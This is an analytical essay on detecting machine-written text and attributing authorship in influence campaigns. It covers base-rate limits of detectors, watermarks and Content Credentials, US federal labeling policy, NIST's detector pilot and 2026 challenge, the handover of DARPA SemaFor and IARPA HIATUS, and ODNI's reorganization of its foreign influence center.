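The ideas in an influence campaign could come from a person or a model. A paid commenter might take talking points from a chatbot and retype them in slang, and a detector of wording would probably miss it. A campaign manager might instead write detailed instructions and have a model turn them into posts. IdeaLens would tend to classify those ideas as human, which would be correct but wouldn't mean the posts were honest.

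Many texts also mix human and machine wording, a case IARPA dropped from its HIATUS test plan. *SPEAR* (Zampieri, 2026) introduced a dataset of human documents in which a model had paraphrased some passages, and reported that existing language models were ineffective at finding them. An analyst may therefore learn that a model contributed to a long document, but not whether it wrote the key claim or only edited the introduction.

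Detectors use different definitions of machine text, so two of them can give different answers about the same post and both be correct. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a language model as machine text, and in one of their sources the lightest edits changed about 2 percent of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the edits pass a certain threshold.

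### How much a flag is worth

Even a perfect detector is less useful when ordinary people use language models. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst has 100,000 posts, 100 of them from a covert campaign. A language model wrote 90 of those 100, and the detector flags every machine-written post and nothing else.

| Share of ordinary posts that are machine-written | Campaign posts flagged | Ordinary posts flagged | Chance that a flagged post is from the campaign |
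|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 999 | about 8% |
| 40% | 90 | 39,960 | about 0.2% |
| 90% | 90 | 89,910 | 0.1% |

A post picked at random has a 0.1 percent chance of belonging to the campaign. If few ordinary people use language models, that chance rises about eightyfold when a detector flags the post as machine-written. If 40 percent of ordinary posts are machine-written, the chance about doubles. At 90 percent, a flag doesn't change the chance, and above that, a human-written post would be slightly more likely to belong to the campaign than a machine-written one.

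A better detector wouldn't change these numbers, because this one already makes no mistakes. The numbers depend on the difference between how often the campaign uses a model and how often everyone else does. IARPA could reasonably assume that this difference was large when it designed HIATUS in early 2022, but the difference has since shrunk. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.1 percent of the better-quality web text collected in August 2026 was machine-generated. The share may differ on social media and will vary by country and platform, so an analyst would need to measure it for the material at hand.

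### Attribution or detection

These figures are good evidence that attribution now matters more than detection. If millions of people use the same models to polish their posts, an analyst gains little from knowing that a machine was involved and needs to know who was behind the post.

But machine writing also makes attribution harder. In the naming study, Pangram labeled 770 of 1,559 public peer reviews as machine-generated, and the models could name the reviewer for only 1 to 4 percent of those. The prompt had asked for a human author, which may have lowered the score. Even so, a person who lets a model write for them probably leaves much less of their personal style in the text. To attribute such posts, an analyst may have to rely on payment records, account details or shared links, all of which HIATUS excludes.

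Detection also works better on accounts than on single posts. An ordinary user might use a model to write some posts, but fewer would use one for all of them. Suppose, again for illustration, that 5 percent of ordinary accounts post only machine text, that every campaign account does so, and that 1 account in 1,000 belongs to the campaign. An account that posts only machine text then has about a 2 percent chance of belonging to the campaign. This is far too low to justify an accusation, but it is twenty times the starting figure, and the analyst can set aside about 95 percent of the accounts.

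A flag can also help expose a fake persona when it contradicts something specific the account claims about itself. If a supposed eyewitness claims to have typed every word from the street, machine-written posts are evidence against that claim. Such posts would be much weaker evidence against someone who says only that they live in Ohio, since a real resident might use a model to write better English.

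Sorting texts this way can also help attribution. Once other evidence has linked a set of posts to a campaign, an analyst can use a detector to pick out the few that people wrote, which were 10 of the 100 in the example above. These may be the most useful posts in the set because they are the most likely to match something else the operator has written.

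## Provenance labels, public tests and the handover of the programs

Analysts would have less to infer if honest publishers marked the origin of their content. The US government has promoted such marks since 2023, but they suit images and video much better than text.

### How signed metadata and watermarks work

Content Credentials, a widely used provenance standard, attach a signed record to a file. A camera that supports them computes a short code, called a hash, from the picture. It puts the hash in the record with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and compute the hash again. If someone has changed even one pixel since the signing, the new hash will differ from the recorded one. Editing software can add its own signed entry for each change.

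A valid signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was real. Metadata is also easy to lose, because many websites remove it from uploads and screenshots don't copy it.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. An image generator can add one by changing many of the image's millions of pixels by amounts too small to see. Software designed to detect the pattern can often still find it after someone compresses or crops the image.

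Text has no such spare room, so a watermark has to affect the choice of words. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the model uses a secret key and the previous word to split its vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists before picking each word. It then slightly favors green words. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words to check for the watermark.

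If half the vocabulary is green each time, an ordinary text of 200 words should have about 100 green words. Fewer than one ordinary text in ten million would have 140 or more by chance, so a text with that many almost certainly has the watermark. In a 20-word post, the same share is 14 green words, and about 6 in 100 ordinary posts of that length would have at least that many by chance. The method therefore works much better on essays than on the short posts typical of influence campaigns.

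Text labels are also easy to remove. Signed metadata is attached to the file, so it is lost when someone copies the words into a post. Paraphrasing with another model replaces many of the green words, and anyone who runs an open model can switch off its watermark. A hostile author can also choose a model that adds no watermark.

For text, then, provenance mainly helps honest publishers. If an agency signed all its official statements, readers who knew to check could recognize a forgery. A missing signature on a forum post means nothing, since almost no forum posts are signed.

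HIATUS's style-based methods need only the text, which survives copying, and don't need the author's cooperation, so they are useful where labels are missing. But the rewriting that removes a watermark can also remove much of an author's style, so these methods are most useful against people who write their own posts and don't disguise their writing.

### Federal policy on labels

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to authenticate and label content and to detect synthetic content. Commerce then had 180 days to write guidance on these tools. The White House budget office had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own content. The order also asked the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider changing them to match.

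NIST, part of the Commerce Department, published the final version of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4) in November 2024. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the three kinds of detection that the report describes. Software can look for provenance data such as watermarks, software can examine the content for inconsistencies, or people such as subject experts can help judge the content. Iyer and colleagues, who work at NIST, add that provenance methods need widespread adoption to make much difference.

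President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The order had given the budget office until about June 2025 to issue instructions to agencies, so the revocation removed the step that would have affected agencies most directly. AI 100-4 was only advice, and NIST staff still cited it after the revocation.

Later that January, the National Security Agency published guidance on Content Credentials with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts. The agencies encouraged organizations to adopt them, especially a "durable" form that adds a watermark and a stored fingerprint of the image. If a website strips the metadata, software can use the watermark or the fingerprint to find the original record. The agencies acknowledged that Content Credentials would not solve the problem alone. The guidance is voluntary and covers images, video and other media files.

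The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats deepfakes mainly as a problem for courts. It describes malicious deepfakes as audio recordings, videos or photos and does not mention text. It recommends that NIST consider turning its deepfake evaluation program, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. It also recommends that the Justice Department encourage agencies that hold hearings to explore a rule like one proposed for the federal courts. Under that proposal, a party who claims that evidence is an AI fake must first offer support for the claim, and the other side must then show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

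The main binding federal rule to take effect in 2026 comes from the Take It Down Act. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. California went further on labels with its AI Transparency Act, which requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems make. Legislators set it to take effect on August 2, 2026. Neither law requires a label on text.

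### NIST's pilot test of text detectors

NIST began a public test of text generators and detectors in April 2024. Generator teams received a topic and about 25 news articles and had to write a summary of up to 250 words for "a supervisory information analyst". Detector teams saw the summaries without the articles and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that seemed more likely to be machine-generated. People also wrote four summaries per topic for comparison. Organizations and individuals from 13 countries made 172 registrations, but only six generator teams and eleven detector teams took part.

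The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen machine summary gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gave every machine summary 0.02 and every human one 0.01 would have a perfect AUC, but a user who read the scores as probabilities of machine authorship would conclude that people had written all the summaries.

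NIST therefore also used the Brier score, the average squared distance between a detector's score and the right answer. If a detector gives a machine summary 0.9, the error is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If it gives 0.2, the error is 0.64. NIST calculated the Brier score separately for machine and human texts. A detector that always answered 0.5 would get 0.25 on both, so a Brier score above 0.25 is worse than the result of answering 0.5 every time.

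Teams could enter many versions of a detector, and the test sets grew with each round:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine summaries | 64 | 430 | 1,503 |
| Human summaries | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| Outside detector teams | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Detector entries | 50 | 137 | 161 |

In the first round, NIST made all the machine summaries itself with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The detectors' AUCs ranged from about 0.4 to 1, and NIST found no statistically significant difference between the two models. One team's best entry separated GPT-4's summaries from the human ones perfectly. Another entry from the same team did slightly worse than guessing on GPT-3.5's summaries, giving them all scores at or near zero.

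The second round added summaries from the outside generator teams. Some of these generators defeated most detectors on AUC, but only a few produced summaries that most detectors gave low scores. NIST published this round's results mainly as color-coded charts, without an average detection rate.

The third round had both near-perfect scores and complete failures. One team's only entry had an AUC of at least 0.995, with very low Brier scores, against 26 of the roughly 50 generator entries. But in 27 generator-detector pairings, the detector did no better than guessing and rated the machine summaries as almost certainly human. In the worst case the AUC was 0.008, meaning the detector rated nearly every human summary as more machine-like than that generator's output.

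Iyer and colleagues concluded that detectors generally improved over the rounds because a growing share of AUCs were close to 1. The evidence is weak because the test sets changed, five of the eleven teams had left by the last round, and one team submitted 92 of the final 161 entries. The third test set also reused summaries from the second, and teams had already seen their results on those.

The pilot shows that a detector's performance depends heavily on which generator produced the text, as academic tests had found. It is less useful as a guide to what detectors can do now, because the general models of late 2026 are much better at this task. It also covered only news summaries and, like the HIATUS test plan, left out text that people and machines wrote together.

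### The 2026 text challenge

NIST's next test also covers whether readers would believe the text. The plan, which NIST (2026) published in February, has three kinds of team. Generator teams build systems that write like people. Prompter teams write instructions for those systems to produce either accurate accounts or misleading ones that the public would find believable. Detector teams judge whether a machine wrote each text and predict what share of the public would believe its main message. NIST wants the misleading texts so that developers can train detectors to recognize them.

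The February plan was inconsistent about this prediction. It defined the believability score as the share of readers who would believe a text, but also counted low scores for misleading texts as a success. A detector would then have done badly by correctly predicting that a convincing lie would fool most people. NIST now judges detectors by how well their predictions match the share of people who believe the text, according to its *GenAI* page for the challenge.

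Pilot teams ran their own detectors and uploaded the scores. The 2026 test is stricter because teams must give NIST their software to run on hidden texts. NIST also plans to name the teams in its report, whereas it identified pilot teams only by codes.

The schedule has slipped. NIST had planned the first scored phase for July and August 2026 and the second for October. By June it had moved the practice run to September and October and listed both scored phases without dates.

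A believability score could help an analyst decide which of many false stories to deal with first, but even a good score would not show who wrote a text or whether it is true.

### Who took over SemaFor and HIATUS

DARPA began handing over SemaFor before the program ended. DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) announced the open catalog of its tools and a series of public contests called AI FORCE. Contestants had to build models that separate fully AI-generated images from authentic ones, including photographs that people had edited without AI. The contests did not cover text.

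In March 2025, DARPA signed an agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, to continue the research. The institute took over AI FORCE and was to award research grants at academic conferences. DARPA also said it was passing SemaFor technology to US government agencies, which it did not name, and helping companies commercialize it.

Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* reports that Aptima, a contractor, was to identify markets for the tools and build prototypes that work outside classified or military settings. Possible users included newsrooms, social media companies and election officials. The article describes Aptima as SemaFor's former test lead, a role DARPA had given to PAR Government Systems in 2021. That experience should help Aptima judge which tools work, but the article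 names no customer and mentions only tests in controlled settings, such as simulated information warfare.

The software and data from HIATUS are going mainly to government. GSA offers agencies and their contractors the program's attribution and privacy software, data and processing scripts for free. Agencies can train the software on their own material, which is useful because a system trained on board game reviews may do badly on intercepted messages. IARPA says outside researchers can request the development data from the University of Maryland's ARLIS laboratory.

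According to GSA's page, IARPA has already passed some of this material to several agencies. The page doesn't name the agencies or specify what they received, so it isn't evidence that analysts use the software in their daily work. It also lists law enforcement uses, such as fighting human trafficking and online fraud. A wrong match there could lead to a criminal investigation of an innocent person, which makes the lack of official accuracy scores more serious.

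HIATUS was scheduled to last 45 months, so it should have ended between June and September 2026. IARPA doesn't appear to have announced its end or an extension.

### IARPA's programs of 2026

None of the programs IARPA announced in 2026 continues HIATUS's work on authorship. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told IARPA to invest in solutions to near-term problems instead of long-term concepts. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on her ODNI 2.0 reorganization justifies the change by saying that long-term concepts "may or may not be relevant" to the intelligence agencies' missions.

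IARPA (2026) released five AI programs on April 29 under a new plan, the Emerging Technology Accelerator. The agency had described them as "lean, agile programs" in *ETA Proposers Day (ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIPHER, LOCUS, MOVES)* (2025). Smith reports in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (2026) that they use a flexible contract type meant to speed up awards and attract commercial firms. One program deals with circuit design, another with satellite and location data, and a third with assessing neurological conditions from video.

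DECIPHER is the closest to HIATUS. Its software is meant to find slang, jargon and coded terms in text and speech, suggest their meanings and track how those change, according to IARPA's *DECIPHER*. An analyst might use it to learn that members of a smuggling group say "books" to mean guns. Shared code words could also suggest that two writers belong to the same group, but IARPA does not list determining authorship or detecting machine-generated text among the program's goals.

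The last program, LocUS, resembles DARPA's older work on manipulated media. LocUS uses sound and images to work out where someone filmed a video. This could show that a clip supposedly of a protest in one city came from another, even if nobody had altered the clip.

A reasonable argument for this shift is that shorter programs can adjust faster. HIATUS took nearly four years to plan and carry out, and in that time general-purpose models learned to detect machine text and identify some authors. But HIATUS funded hidden tests, explanations an analyst can check, and software that protects writers from identification, all of which commercial developers have little reason to work on.

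### The Foreign Malign Influence Center

Gabbard's reorganization also affected ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, a likely user of HIATUS. When ODNI launched the program in 2022, it listed countering foreign malign influence, the center's purpose, among the possible uses. Congress had authorized the center in the same 2019 defense act that provided for the deepfake prize. It is not publicly known whether the center ever used HIATUS software.

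On August 20, 2025, Gabbard announced that ODNI would reduce the center and move its core functions to the National Intelligence Council and another ODNI office. ODNI said the center was redundant because the council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center already monitored foreign influence. It also said the previous administration had used the center and its predecessors to justify suppressing free speech. As its main example, it said the center's predecessor had coordinated with Twitter and other companies on their responses to the *New York Post*'s October 2020 story about Hunter Biden's laptop.

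Critics disputed both reasons. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* argues that the center told the public about foreign operations without recommending censorship or telling people what to believe. Before the 2024 election, for example, it exposed a Russian video that purported to show someone destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania. It also reported Iran's efforts to damage Trump's candidacy, which is evidence against the charge that it worked only for Democrats.

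The two sides were partly arguing about different periods. ODNI's laptop example involved an earlier office in October 2020, while Just Security defended the center's conduct in 2024. Good conduct in 2024 doesn't settle what officials said to Twitter four years earlier. But the laptop example is weak support for a claim about the previous administration, because Trump was president in October 2020 and that administration had not yet taken office.

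Several offices can each monitor foreign influence without any of them putting the evidence together, so the center was not necessarily redundant. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, rejected ODNI's claim that the center duplicated other work and told Newsday that Gabbard was ending it "in all but name". By law it can't formally close until the end of 2028. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, later wrote that ODNI had reassigned many of the foreign influence center's duties and fragmented the work. ODNI estimated that the cut would save at least $7 million a year, only about 1 percent of the $700 million it expected from the whole reorganization.

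Coordination matters because a style match from software like HIATUS needs support from other evidence. If that evidence is spread among several offices, a good match is less likely to lead to a public warning.

The FBI also shut its task force on foreign influence early in Trump's second term, and the center's partner organization, the State Department's Global Engagement Center, closed in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, published in October 2026, describes secret influence campaigns by Russia, China and Iran that continued as the administration scaled back its response.

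The administration continued some of the work. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told cyber and intelligence agencies to make election defense a priority (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*). About two weeks later, however, states and companies were reporting less federal help before the midterms (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*).
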